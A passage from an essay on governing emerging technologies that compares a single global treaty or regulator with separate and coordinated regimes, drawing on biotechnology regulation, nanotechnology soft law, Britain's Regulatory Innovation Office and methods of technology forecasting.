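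Member states could override the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. They could also change the treaty by a similar vote, for instance to add a technology, and the change would bind every party, including those that voted against it. Wilson's model was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But under the Protocol, a two-thirds vote can only tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new group of chemicals in 2016 required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Protocol is therefore no precedent for the most ambitious part of Wilson's plan, the power to add future technologies without a new round of ratification.

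The treaty would also leave much to the experts' judgment. Davies thought it highly unlikely that artificial self-replicating devices could survive outside a laboratory, because they would need the right surroundings and "food". Experts who agreed with him might find no reasonable grounds for concern, while a more cautious group could have the devices banned worldwide on the same evidence.

Suppose that the robots cannot copy themselves but leak a toxic coating into one region's groundwater. Wilson's treaty would not apply, because it covers only technologies that pose a global catastrophic risk or an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of severe and permanent damage to humanity's future. Wilson cites a rough guide under which an event that killed 10,000 people would not be a global catastrophe but one that killed 10 million would.

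Baum's broader regime would cover such a leak. Wilson's test would probably exclude quantum computing, most neurotechnology, and the everyday risks of AI and nanomaterials. The narrower treaty is easier to defend because every country has a stake in avoiding a global catastrophe, but it would leave most of today's piecemeal rules in place.

### Who could make the treaty

Wilson and Baum went through the organisations that might produce such a treaty.

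| Route | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only member states and certain UN bodies can put items on the agenda |
| UN Economic and Social Council | Broad remit; consults more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations | Only states can propose text; less experience with treaties |
| World Health Organization | Already works on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Tight budget; only one treaty by 2013, on tobacco |
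| UNESCO | Already works on the ethics of technology | Usually prefers non-binding texts |
| OECD | Scientific and economic influence | Only 34 members at the time, all developed countries |
| UN Environment Programme | Experience with treaties on ozone and hazardous waste | Some of the risks are not environmental |
| A new body | Could cover every field and involve the other organisations | An existing organisation or a conference would have to create it |

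They thought the new body was perhaps the best option. It would first study the technologies' benefits, risks and ethics, and could later draft a treaty. In the longer paper, Wilson had leaned towards an existing organisation such as the UN, which already had money and political influence.

They thought none of the routes would be easy, partly because of the treaty fatigue mentioned earlier. They expected that overcoming it would take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or a catastrophe.

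### What governments did instead

By 2026 many governments did see an imminent threat, but it came from AI, and the new international instruments mostly covered AI alone.

The UN created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Its 40 experts published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments were due in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and their first full assessment is due in 2027 (Capital FM, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*). The experts described a version of the Collingridge dilemma for AI.

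The panel somewhat resembles the early stage of Wilson and Baum's new body, which would also have started with research. But it has none of the powers Wilson wanted for his experts. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A formal finding like that could have obliged every member state to act under Wilson's treaty, whereas the UN panel's findings only inform governments.

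WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel also found more than 40 existing frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI. The panel called them fragmented and inconsistent, and noted that hardly anyone tests whether they work. This duplication is within a single technology, whereas Baum had worried about separate regimes for separate technologies. Treaty fatigue does not seem to have stopped governments from producing texts, though it may help explain why so few are binding. The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but it covers only AI.

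In September, the members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted another text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is mostly about using AI in industry and preparing workers for it. The G20 (2026) attached a list of objectives that companies and research institutions support voluntarily. All the members also backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). This weakens the prospects of both designs, since Davies and Wilson each depended on governments being willing to create a powerful new body.

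Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, is trying for something stronger. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
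- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Wilson's treaty and the British compact both include compulsory reporting and outside inspection, but the British announcement does not mention a court, penalties or any body that could order a developer to stop. Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He would need the United States to agree, but President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

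A supporter of integration could reply that a regime has to start somewhere, and that governments could later widen one of the AI bodies, much as Wilson's treaty would begin with three fields and add others. UNESCO had a similar opportunity after its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. They adopted a separate recommendation for neurotechnology in November 2025 instead of widening the first.

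## The case for governing each technology separately

Baum's case depends on emerging technologies being alike in the ways that matter to a regulator. Most defenders of separate regimes deny this, though their reasons are quite different. Several of them would dislike a regime for each technology almost as much as one regime for all.

### The law of the horse

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, recalls Judge Frank Easterbrook arguing at a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a law of the horse. People buy horses, steal them and get kicked by them, but lawyers handle those cases using the law of contracts, crime and injuries. Sommer, in *Against Cyberlaw*, argued more generally that technologies do not usually define bodies of law, and that lawyers who treat them as if they did will produce bad law.

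The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses developed a more careful version of this argument. In a 2013 article, *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology*, she argued that "technology" is a poor target for regulation, and that lawmakers should ask how to adjust the law when new technology changes what people can do. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), she had already pointed out that the contraceptive pill and nuclear power raise very different legal questions, and that most new technology needs no new law. For example, existing traffic rules apply to cars with electric windows, and a Massachusetts court accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted one on a telegram.

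When a technology does cause legal trouble, Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the trouble into four kinds. Railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which have almost nothing else in common, provide examples:

- Lawmakers may need a special rule. Railways were dangerous enough to require their own safety laws.
- Existing law may be unclear. Lawyers did not know whether an IVF embryo was a person, property or something else.
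- A rule may cover too much or too little. Carriers had to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which was impractical for a railway.
- The reason for a rule may disappear. The law assumed that a right to cross someone's land was personal unless the holder owned property nearby, which made little sense for a railway company.

Legislators can fix each of these by changing a rule about safety, property or transport, without a law on "technology". Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, similarly advises regulators to understand a problem and the chain of causes behind it. On that approach, a carbon nanotube that scars the lungs would be regulated like asbestos, and there is little reason to put it under the same regime as a quantum computer.

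A supporter of integration can use the same evidence. If railways and IVF raised the same four kinds of problem, the next technology probably will too, and people who have seen the problems before should recognise them sooner. Bennett Moses partly agrees. She thinks a general theory can help people draft laws and plan reforms early, but that no theory can determine whether a particular technology needs regulating. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, complain that scholars who treat each technology as exceptional keep reinventing "the regulatory wheel". Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, describes a problem that can arise in any field: a new technology changes the setting that people had in mind when they wrote a rule. The people who wrote a rule letting police follow a suspect in the street, for example, may have assumed that following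 people takes a lot of officers. Phone tracking removes that limit while the rule stays the same.

All this is a good reason for lawyers in different fields to share what they learn, but it is not nearly enough to justify a single regulator. Bennett Moses's argument is also a problem for anyone who wants a separate regime for each technology. If technology is a poor target for regulation, then an AI Act has a poor target too, and governments should organise their rules around problems such as injury, fraud and invasion of privacy.

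### Products and uses

US officials applied a related idea to biotechnology. By the mid-1980s scientists could move genes between unrelated species, and a White House working group had to decide whether existing laws were adequate. It concluded that they mostly were. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gives two reasons: existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and no single statute seemed available because genetic engineering would produce a wide range of products.

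The framework therefore divides the work according to what a product is for, whatever technique its makers used:

| Agency | Main responsibilities in 1986 |
|---|---|
| FDA | Most food, human and animal drugs, medical devices |
| Department of Agriculture | Plants, plant pests, animal vaccines, meat and poultry |
| EPA | Microbes used as pesticides, and most other engineered microbes |

Where two agencies had jurisdiction, one was to lead. For example, the EPA led reviews of microbial pesticides, but the Department of Agriculture took part if the microbe might also be a plant pest. The agencies also committed to making their reviews about equally rigorous.

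Sending each product to the regulator for its sector makes use of existing expertise. Drug regulators who already know how to judge insulin can review insulin made by engineered bacteria, without waiting for a biotechnology agency to learn how. Regulators did much the same with AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how they applied sector rules to predictive systems in hiring, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT appeared. Some US legislators now want a dedicated AI agency, while others would keep adapting existing laws.

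In *Gaps, Inexperience, Inconsistencies, and Overlaps*, the law professor Gregory Mandel (2004) examined how the framework had worked for engineered plants and animals. He counted at least twelve statutes and five agencies or services, and concluded that they had confused both industry and the public. Some of the confusion came from duplication. When companies developed corn that makes its own insecticide, the EPA studied whether it harmed butterflies, because butterflies were not the intended target. The Department of Agriculture's plant health service also studied the butterflies, because they eat weeds and a decline in their numbers might mean more weeds.

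In other cases, the responsible agency was poorly suited to the job. The main danger from engineered salmon is to the environment, but the EPA had decided that it had no authority over them, so the FDA had to assess the danger without much expertise in ecology. The plant health service needed to know how far apart to keep engineered and ordinary crops so that no pollen crossed between them. It seems to have doubled a distance that officials used elsewhere to keep contamination down to 0.1%. Nobody had evidence that this would reduce contamination to zero.

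Mandel thought the worst outcome was for two agencies to reach different conclusions about one product, as they did with engineered cotton. The plant health service found that none of cotton's relatives in the United States had definite weedy tendencies. The EPA found a risk that the crop would cross with wild cotton in southern Florida, southern Arizona and Hawaii. This example is weaker than it looks, because a cross need not produce a weed and so both findings could be true.

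Although he criticized the framework severely, he proposed dividing the work better among several agencies rather than creating a single regulator. The FDA would judge risks to human health, the EPA risks to the environment, and the Department of Agriculture risks to crops and livestock. Several agencies would still review a product with several kinds of risk, but its developer would submit the information only once.

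Mandel rejected the idea that regulators should ignore technique. Many countries have a "process-based" system, which the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) describes as covering foods and crops modified by specified genetic engineering techniques. Under a product-based system, regulators consider only the result. Mandel argued that the technique is a reasonable guide to risk because engineering allows much bigger changes than breeding. Salmon with natural modifications seemed to reach at most four times the normal size, while engineered salmon had averaged eleven times at certain ages. He added that all three agencies had, in practice, begun to use genetic engineering as a trigger for at least some of their rules.

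US officials have still not settled how to regulate engineered organisms. The Department of Agriculture moved towards a product-based system in 2020, but a court struck down the new rule in December 2024, restoring an older system that depends largely on whether the developer used a plant pest. In May 2026 the department asked the public whether it should keep treating engineered organisms separately at all, according to the National Law Review's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). It had planned to propose a new rule in July but had not done so by early August (National Law Review's *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026)). The EU's new rules for gene-edited plants also move towards judging the product. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) welcomes both changes and argues that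 regulators should treat all engineered crops like conventional ones.

Few people think the framework is easy to use. After ordering an update in 2015, the White House acknowledged that smaller companies could struggle to navigate it. In January 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, found that the framework had left regulatory gaps, according to Mondaq's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options To Modernize Oversight Of Biotechnology Products*. The commission suggested a short form that would tell each developer which agency was in charge. If the agencies could agree on which one that was, the form would clear up much of the confusion at very little cost.

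Supporters of integration have a stronger objection than confusion, which is that a product-based system, like Davies's department, has little to work with until there is a product. Such a system also works badly for general-purpose AI models, because thousands of products may contain the same model, and each sector's regulator would have to examine it again. But the obvious solution to that second problem is one regulator for general-purpose AI models, which would not need expertise in unrelated products such as cotton.

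### Small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In the textbook method, officials rank their values, list all the options, predict the consequences of each and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and adjust it when the results disappoint. People with different values can often agree on the next step even if they disagree about the goal.

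Lindblom also saw an advantage in having many agencies and interest groups. Each ignores some of the consequences of what it wants, but somebody else usually cares about them and will object.

The philosopher Karl Popper had already defended small steps, which he called "piecemeal social engineering", in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought reformers, like scientists, learn mainly from their mistakes. If a government reforms one institution, such as health insurance, and the reform fails, the damage is limited and the cause is fairly easy to find. A government that redesigns all of society changes so many things that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

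Separate regimes for five emerging technologies could serve as experiments in regulation. One might require approval before a product is sold, while another relies on compensation after it causes harm. Officials could learn something from comparing them, though the fields differ too much for a clean test.

However, Popper and Baum used "piecemeal" differently. Popper cared about the size of a step and how easily a government could reverse it, whereas Baum meant having a separate regime for each technology. A government could build a single regime in small steps, starting with a shared whistleblowing office and adding to it if it worked. It could also create a separate regime in one large step, as the EU did with the AI Act.

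The political scientist Yehezkel Dror raised another difficulty in 1964. He argued that muddling through works only if current policy is fairly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. A new technology may meet none of these conditions, and often there is no current policy to adjust. Lindblom replied to his critics in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy faster than an occasional big one. That is plausible for an agency that can change its own rules in a few months, but much less so for a legislature that needs years.

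Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. Trial and error is a terrible way to decide how to contain an engineered pathogen, even if it is a sensible way to settle the labeling of gene-edited tomatoes. If a field could produce what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, small steps are the wrong method for governing that field. A grand design would help only if its designers knew enough to get it right the first time, and Popper's main point was that they usually do not.

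### Bad forecasts and capture

Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, considers technologies that are far from fully developed and can evolve unpredictably. The less developed the technology, the more likely a rule is to go wrong, for instance by cutting off a line of research that would have brought large benefits. Gervais concludes that governments should regulate such technologies differently and probably less.

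Adam Thierer, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that governments rarely correct their mistakes. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never changed and 17% had changed only once. He would rely mostly on soft law, including private certification and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under looser rules. Courts and regulators could still act after something went wrong. He accepts that formal rules and even bans may be justified for some harms, such as those that are very likely, irreversible or catastrophic.

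In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson argues that people react to new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and usually regret the legislation. He also expects industries to capture the rules meant to restrain them, because large companies have a lot to gain from shaping a rule, while the public's losses are spread too thinly for most people to notice. Mississippi's age-verification law for social media is one of his examples. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Dickinson would rely on the general law of contracts, injuries and crime, which judges can extend to new cases one at a time.

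On this view, a single regime would not only spread its mistakes to every field but also give lobbyists a single address. (Whether industries find large merged agencies easier to capture is an empirical question, and the theory could go either way.)

The problem of relying on forecasts affects some rules much more than others. A detailed rule about which nanomaterials may go into paint depends on a good guess about nanomaterials. Rules that protect researchers who report a danger, or that require serious accidents to be reported, need almost no forecasting, so a general regime could apply rules like these from the start. Thierer also provides evidence for a general regime, observing that technologies increasingly build on one another and blur the boundaries between sectors, while US agencies and congressional committees keep their old divisions.

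Dickinson's courts are weak in a different way, because they mostly act after someone has been harmed. Mandel had already explained that this is a poor safeguard in biotechnology, since the harm may take years to appear and the evidence may show only that the product probably caused it. By the time the harm appears, the company may have closed, or the damages may be more than it can pay.

The argument from ignorance does not lead everyone to restraint, either. Gervais recommends the precautionary principle as the best, and possibly the only, coherent framework for regulating these technologies. Dickinson objects to special rules for particular technologies and wants the same general law to apply to all of them, so in a sense he supports a single regime and thinks it already exists.

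### Separate rules and separate institutions

Most of these arguments are about rules. Even if they succeed, one regulator could still apply different rules to implants and industrial chemicals. All four combinations of rules and institutions exist or have had a serious proposal:

| | One institution | Several institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Common rules** | Davies's proposed department, with one procedure for all products | National Environmental Policy Act, which requires all federal agencies to study the effects of major actions |
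| **Different rules** | FDA, with separate rules for food, drugs and devices | Coordinated Framework, with three agencies applying their own statutes |

Supporters of separate institutions therefore need a further argument. They usually cite expertise, but a large agency can have expert divisions. The plant health service lacked population geneticists, and merging it with the EPA might have fixed this just as well as the transfer of authority Mandel proposed.

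Lindblom's point about rival agencies is more promising, because a second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency misses 20% of dangerous products. If a second, equally good agency reviews the same products independently, only 4% of the dangerous ones get past both. But a second review also blocks more safe products. If each agency wrongly rejects 10% of them and a developer needs both approvals, 19% never reach the market.

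Two agencies reviewing the same product are not fully independent, since they often read the same studies. If the first agency missed 20% of dangerous products and the second caught only a quarter of those, 15% would still get through. A second review is worth having where missing a danger is much worse than losing a useful product, as with an engineered pathogen. It is harder to justify for a headset that is supposed to improve concentration.

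But a separate regime for each technology would not provide this protection, because each product would normally have only one reviewer. The protection comes from overlap, which Mandel wanted to reduce. A single regime could provide it deliberately by setting up two review teams, although both would answer to the same boss.

With separate institutions, a bad director or a careless reorganisation damages only one field. Davies worried, however, that small agencies are easier to cut. Both risks are real, and which is larger probably depends more on the government of the day than on the technologies.

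### The questions that recur

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, took up the old dispute about whether technology law is a real subject. Greely (2020), in *The Law of the Tetrapods*, finds four issues that appear in many fields: privacy, security, property and responsibility. (Tetrapods are four-limbed animals, a group that includes the horse.) He also finds five questions that regulators face again and again with very different technologies:

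- Which agency should regulate?
- Should it act before a product reaches the market, or afterwards?
- Which jurisdiction should be in charge?
- How will regulators get new information, and how will they use it?
- How can good regulation get through the political process?

Greely concludes that it may make sense to develop a true field of technology law. His list also gives Baum some support, because forecasting, laboratory transparency and whistleblowing are all ways of getting information, and Baum's political argument is an answer to the last question on the list.

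The answers vary much more than the questions. For example, the brain implant described earlier needs approval before sale, while the headset may not. The FDA can require an implant's maker to report injuries, but Mandel pointed out that the plant health service lost its authority to watch for unexpected effects from an engineered crop once it cleared the crop.

Crootof and Ard separate doubts about institutions, such as who has the authority and competence to decide, from doubts about whether an old rule applies or still serves its purpose. An official who had worked through both kinds of doubt in biotechnology could bring useful questions to neurotechnology, but answering them would still require people who understand the brain.

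## The case for coordination without merger

In their article for Issues in Science and Technology, Marchant and Wallach accept much of the case against a single regulator and go further, arguing that no single entity can fully govern even one emerging technology. Agencies, courts, companies, insurers, standards bodies and campaign groups all help to shape a field like synthetic biology, and most of them would continue to do so after any merger of regulators. They say older problems were simpler. For example, one agency and a small group of companies could usually deal with asbestos in the workplace.

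Baum could accept all this, since he never claimed that a regulator would act alone. But if so many people govern each field, merging the official bodies would leave most of the confusion in place.

### A committee for each technology

Marchant and Wallach want a Governance Coordination Committee for each technology. They compare it to an orchestra conductor, who plays none of the instruments. In their 2013 Phoenix talk, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, they described a lean body with a mandate to avoid regulation where possible.

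The committee would start by listing every public or private programme that governs its technology and looking for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It would then bring together the people who could fix them. With drones, for instance, it might point out that the Federal Aviation Administration did not deal with surveillance, and meet companies, legislators and campaigners to work out who should oversee it and who should pay. It would try soft law first and recommend legislation only if soft law was impossible or insufficient.

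In the United States, the National Research Council already runs committees on controversial technologies. It typically picks 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake, who meet for a year or two, partly in private, and write a report they can all sign. A coordination committee would work in the open with everyone who has a stake, sometimes hundreds of organisations, and would not need them to agree. Marchant and Wallach think this would suit disputes that are partly about values. They doubt it would work once people have taken sides, as they have over genetically modified food, so they proposed starting with either AI and robotics or synthetic biology.

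A council of representatives from the committees would share information and look for problems that affect several technologies or arise when they converge. This part of the plan comes closest to Baum's concerns, though Marchant and Wallach describe it in only one sentence. For the brain implant described earlier, the council would have to get the nanotechnology, neurotechnology and AI committees to agree on advice, which regulators could still ignore.

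### Nanotechnology's overlapping programmes

Their main example of the disorder is American nanotechnology policy in the 2000s. These were some of the groups at work:

| Programme | Who ran it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Federal government | Coordinated much of the agencies' work and held meetings |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | Wilson Center, a think tank, with Pew | Published reports on gaps in regulation and held meetings |
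| International Council on Nanotechnology | Companies and other stakeholders | Kept a database of risk studies and a guide to safe handling, and held meetings |
| Centers for Nanotechnology in Society | Universities, with National Science Foundation money | Studied governance and tried new ways of involving the public |
| Nano Risk Framework | DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund | Offered companies a voluntary way to manage risks |
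| Technical standards | ISO, ASTM and IEEE | Debated and developed safety and governance proposals |

Marchant and Wallach count more than a dozen significant soft-law programmes for nanotechnology alone. They admit the variety was partly a strength, but think nobody combined the programmes into something large enough to make a real difference.

The example is better evidence of duplication than of harm, because Marchant and Wallach do not name a danger that went unaddressed as a result. At least three of the groups in the table were already trying to bring the others together, and the new committee they propose might only have added another. They recognise that having several coordinators for one technology defeats the purpose, but they do not explain how theirs would replace the rest.

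They consider the International Council on Nanotechnology the closest precedent. Its main income was a fee of $50,000 a year from each industry member, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. By 2015 it was no longer active.

### Influence without authority

The Issues in Science and Technology article leaves open where a committee would get its authority, who would choose its members, to whom it would answer and whether it should be public or private. It describes funding as probably the hardest question. Congress or a foundation could pay, or government and industry could share the cost, as the EPA and carmakers do for the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The article advises against relying on industry alone.

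They suggest that a committee with enough influence could play people off against each other. It might warn an industry that it would recommend a law, which would probably be more bureaucratic, unless the industry set up a scheme to govern itself. But the threat works only if companies expect the legislature to act, and the proposal rests on the idea that legislatures are too slow.

Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, have a better answer, which is to borrow authority from people who already have it. Take the headset that gamers wear to sharpen their attention. Suppose that a committee persuades most manufacturers to sign a code that bars sales to children:

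- The FTC can act against a manufacturer that signs the code and breaks it, because a broken public promise deceives customers.
- If a child is hurt, a court can treat the code as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, even if this one never signed.
- An insurer can refuse to cover a manufacturer that does not follow the code. Insurers have increasingly demanded risk management programmes from companies that handle nanomaterials.
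- Large buyers can insist on certified products.

Journals and research funders could apply similar pressure to scientists. These methods work best on people who need customers, insurance, grants or publications. They would have little effect on a small manufacturer that sells online without insurance, and even less on someone developing a pathogen in secret.

### The attempt with AI

Wallach began a pilot project for AI and robotics in 2016. It aimed to create an international committee, complemented by national and regional ones, instead of the American committee originally planned. In 2018 the sponsors, staff and legal form were still undecided. Wallach and Marchant had noticed that organisations working on AI were wary of competitors and would avoid any body that seemed likely to take over their ideas and authority.

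They proposed starting with a global congress, which would agree preliminary guidelines for using algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain and lay the foundations for a permanent committee. Wallach later led the organising of an International Congress for the Governance of AI. Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021) records a session that March on getting AI governance initiatives to work together, with another planned for April. No permanent committee of the kind they proposed seems to have been formed.

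The UN's AI panel has since counted the existing frameworks, which was part of the committee's job, and found them fragmented. Wallach still argues for soft law, but partly because nothing stronger is available. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen complain in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that governments are too slow to create an international AI regime with the authority to enforce its rules.

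### Principles from Washington and Paris

Other, less ambitious attempts at coordination have gone further in practice. In March 2011 the White House sent federal agencies a memorandum of principles for overseeing emerging technologies. Agencies were to rely on sound science, involve the public, weigh benefits against costs, stay flexible, coordinate with one another and avoid holding back innovation without good reason.

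The memorandum could not compel an agency to do anything, and it applied only as far as existing statutes allowed. It had some indirect force because one of its signers ran the White House office that reviews important draft regulations and can send them back. But if an agency does not want to write a rule, that office can only suggest it. In 2011 the office's reviews also did not cover independent agencies such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the three bodies responsible for the headset.

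The OECD's five-element framework covers many more countries but has even less force, because it is only a policy paper. Countries that sign up to the OECD's formal recommendations, such as those on AI and neurotechnology, are at least expected to follow them.

### Britain's Regulatory Innovation Office

Britain went further in October 2024, when the government set up a staffed Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) to help new technologies past regulatory barriers while keeping them safe. Unlike Marchant and Wallach's committees, it is a single office that works across technologies. It started with space, drones, engineering biology and AI in healthcare, and ministers added robotics and defence technology in 2026.

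David Willetts, who chairs the office, told a committee of MPs in July 2026 that it had slightly more than 30 staff and could not give regulators instructions. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he described its method as a "sharpened carrot". The carrot is two funds worth a total of about £12 million a year, sharpened by the support of ministers, who write to regulators about their priorities.

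The RIO has been useful where the problem was confusion or a shortage of staff. One company wanted to spread slug pellets by drone and thought it needed separate approvals from the aviation and workplace safety regulators. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Regulators and growth* (2026), Willetts told peers that the RIO brought the company and both regulators together, and that the workplace regulator decided it did not need to approve some of what the company was worried about.

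He also described a scheme for food grown from animal cells, which usually takes five years to approve. The RIO put about £1.5 million into a sandbox at the Food Standards Agency to try to halve that time. The agency told the RIO that this backing also gave some legal protection, because other food companies would find it harder to challenge the decision to prioritise these products.

The office's overall results are harder to judge. Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) reported working with more than 40 regulators and 150 businesses in its first year, but these counts measure activity more than results. Willetts told MPs that applications to sell new foods had nearly doubled since faster approvals were announced, but also that the office published no performance measures of its own.

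The RIO's contribution is hard to separate from everybody else's. Drones now carry blood samples between London hospitals in two minutes instead of more than thirty, but the Department for Transport had given the aviation regulator an extra £16 million for its work on drones, more than the RIO's two funds combined. Willetts was frustrated that the operator needed new clearance each time it took essentially the same service to another health authority.

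Regulators can also coordinate without a central body. The four regulators for finance, competition, data protection and communications formed their own forum before the RIO existed. *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (Jones, 2025) reports that the forum's one-year pilot of a joint advice service helped 20 young companies. That is a modest number, but each company got one answer instead of up to four.

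The RIO is less suited to finding risks that nobody is managing, because it hears mostly from companies that want to sell something. Companies do sometimes ask for more rules. Willetts said robotics start-ups want basic guidance because otherwise they have to wait for lawsuits that only their richest competitors can afford. But in July it was an MP, Allison Gardner, who raised the problem of medical AI that becomes less reliable after a hospital has installed it. She called its monitoring very ad hoc. Willetts accepted that the RIO had worked much more with the regulator that approves such systems than with the one that inspects hospitals.

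### Gaps that need a law

A coordinator without authority may be able to close a gap with advice and money if a regulator has overlooked a problem or lacks the staff to deal with it. Supporters of integration object that it cannot, and they are right when nobody has the legal power to act. For example, the US plant health service had no authority over engineered crops it had already cleared, and repeated complaints from a committee would not have given it any.

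A merger alone would not have helped either, because the combined agency would have inherited the same statute, which the legislature would still have had to change. A single regime has an advantage only if the legislature gives it general authority to act on technologies nobody has thought of yet.

Willetts thinks a super-regulator with power over all the others would be "very high risk" and incredibly complicated. But others in Britain want a stronger coordinator. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) calls for a statutory innovation office with powers across every sector to oversee trials under modified rules. The government plans a milder version. A new bill would let it suspend legislation during a trial and make the change permanent if the trial succeeded (UK government, *Regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). The powers should be ready in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor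 takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). Both proposals would mainly relax rules, so they would do more to reduce delays and overlaps than to address dangers that no rule covers.

Supporters of coordination usually reply to the objection that a coordinator can start sooner and is easier to undo. The RIO opened about three months after the election that brought its sponsors to power, while Davies expected many of the changes in his plan to take a decade or more. Being easy to undo also helps when nobody knows much about a technology. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that, by default, officials keep revising regulation as they learn, and an advisory committee is much easier to revise than a treaty like Wilson's.

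But a coordinator can also disappear through neglect. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies ended in 2011. Britain's Better Regulation Executive, founded in 2005 to improve regulation across government, shrank under the next government and eventually became a unit in the business department. LBC's *William Sargent appointed to lead returning Better Regulation Executive* reports that the Chancellor has restored it, with its former chairman back in charge. The RIO's parent department lasted only three years. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped it and moved its responsibilities to a new business department. If a nanomaterial takes twenty years to damage people's lungs, the committee responsible for watching for that harm may close before it appears.

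Governments could set up a coordinator while legislators were still debating a single regime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten regulatory gaps. A coordinator starts work after one year and closes three of them. A single regime takes six years to create and closes eight, including those three. Over ten years, the coordinator alone provides 27 gap-years of protection (three gaps for nine years), the regime alone provides 32, and the coordinator followed by the regime provides 47.

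The coordinator could make the problem look solved, and legislators could then lose interest and delay the regime. On these numbers, each year of extra delay adds five gap-years, and starting with a coordinator is still the better choice unless the extra delay exceeds three years.

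## Can one forecasting office serve every technology?

Baum assumed that forecasting skill depends mostly on method, so one office could forecast for every field. This requires methods that work in many fields and are accurate enough in each. The methods seem to work across fields. Their accuracy varies a lot between fields, but it is less clear that specialist offices would do better.

### The main methods

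Trend extrapolation means measuring something over time, such as the cost of a solar panel, and assuming the pattern will continue. It can work for very old technologies as well as new ones. War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* charts the performance of direct-fire weapons, which has risen fairly steadily for 700 years. But forecasters need past measurements, and a technology in its first year has hardly any.

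Expert panels can make predictions even when there is no trend to extrapolate. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of everybody's answers and revise their own over several rounds. According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the method improved a generation of forecasts.

In a prediction market, people bet on events. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) explains that the price works as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when a new implant wins approval sells for 30 cents, the implied chance of approval is 30%. People who forecast well gain money, which gives them more influence over later prices.

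Horizon scanning comes earlier than the other methods. Scanners look for weak signs of technologies that may matter later, discard most of them and assess the rest. Greely (2022), in *Governing emerging technologies*, compares it to watching areas of low pressure off West Africa, most of which never become hurricanes. Scanning produces a list of things to watch, usually without probabilities.

These methods are not specific to one field, and people have already used them in many. The National Academies reviewed three systems that each tracked several areas, including information technology, biotechnology and energy.

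### How past forecasts turned out

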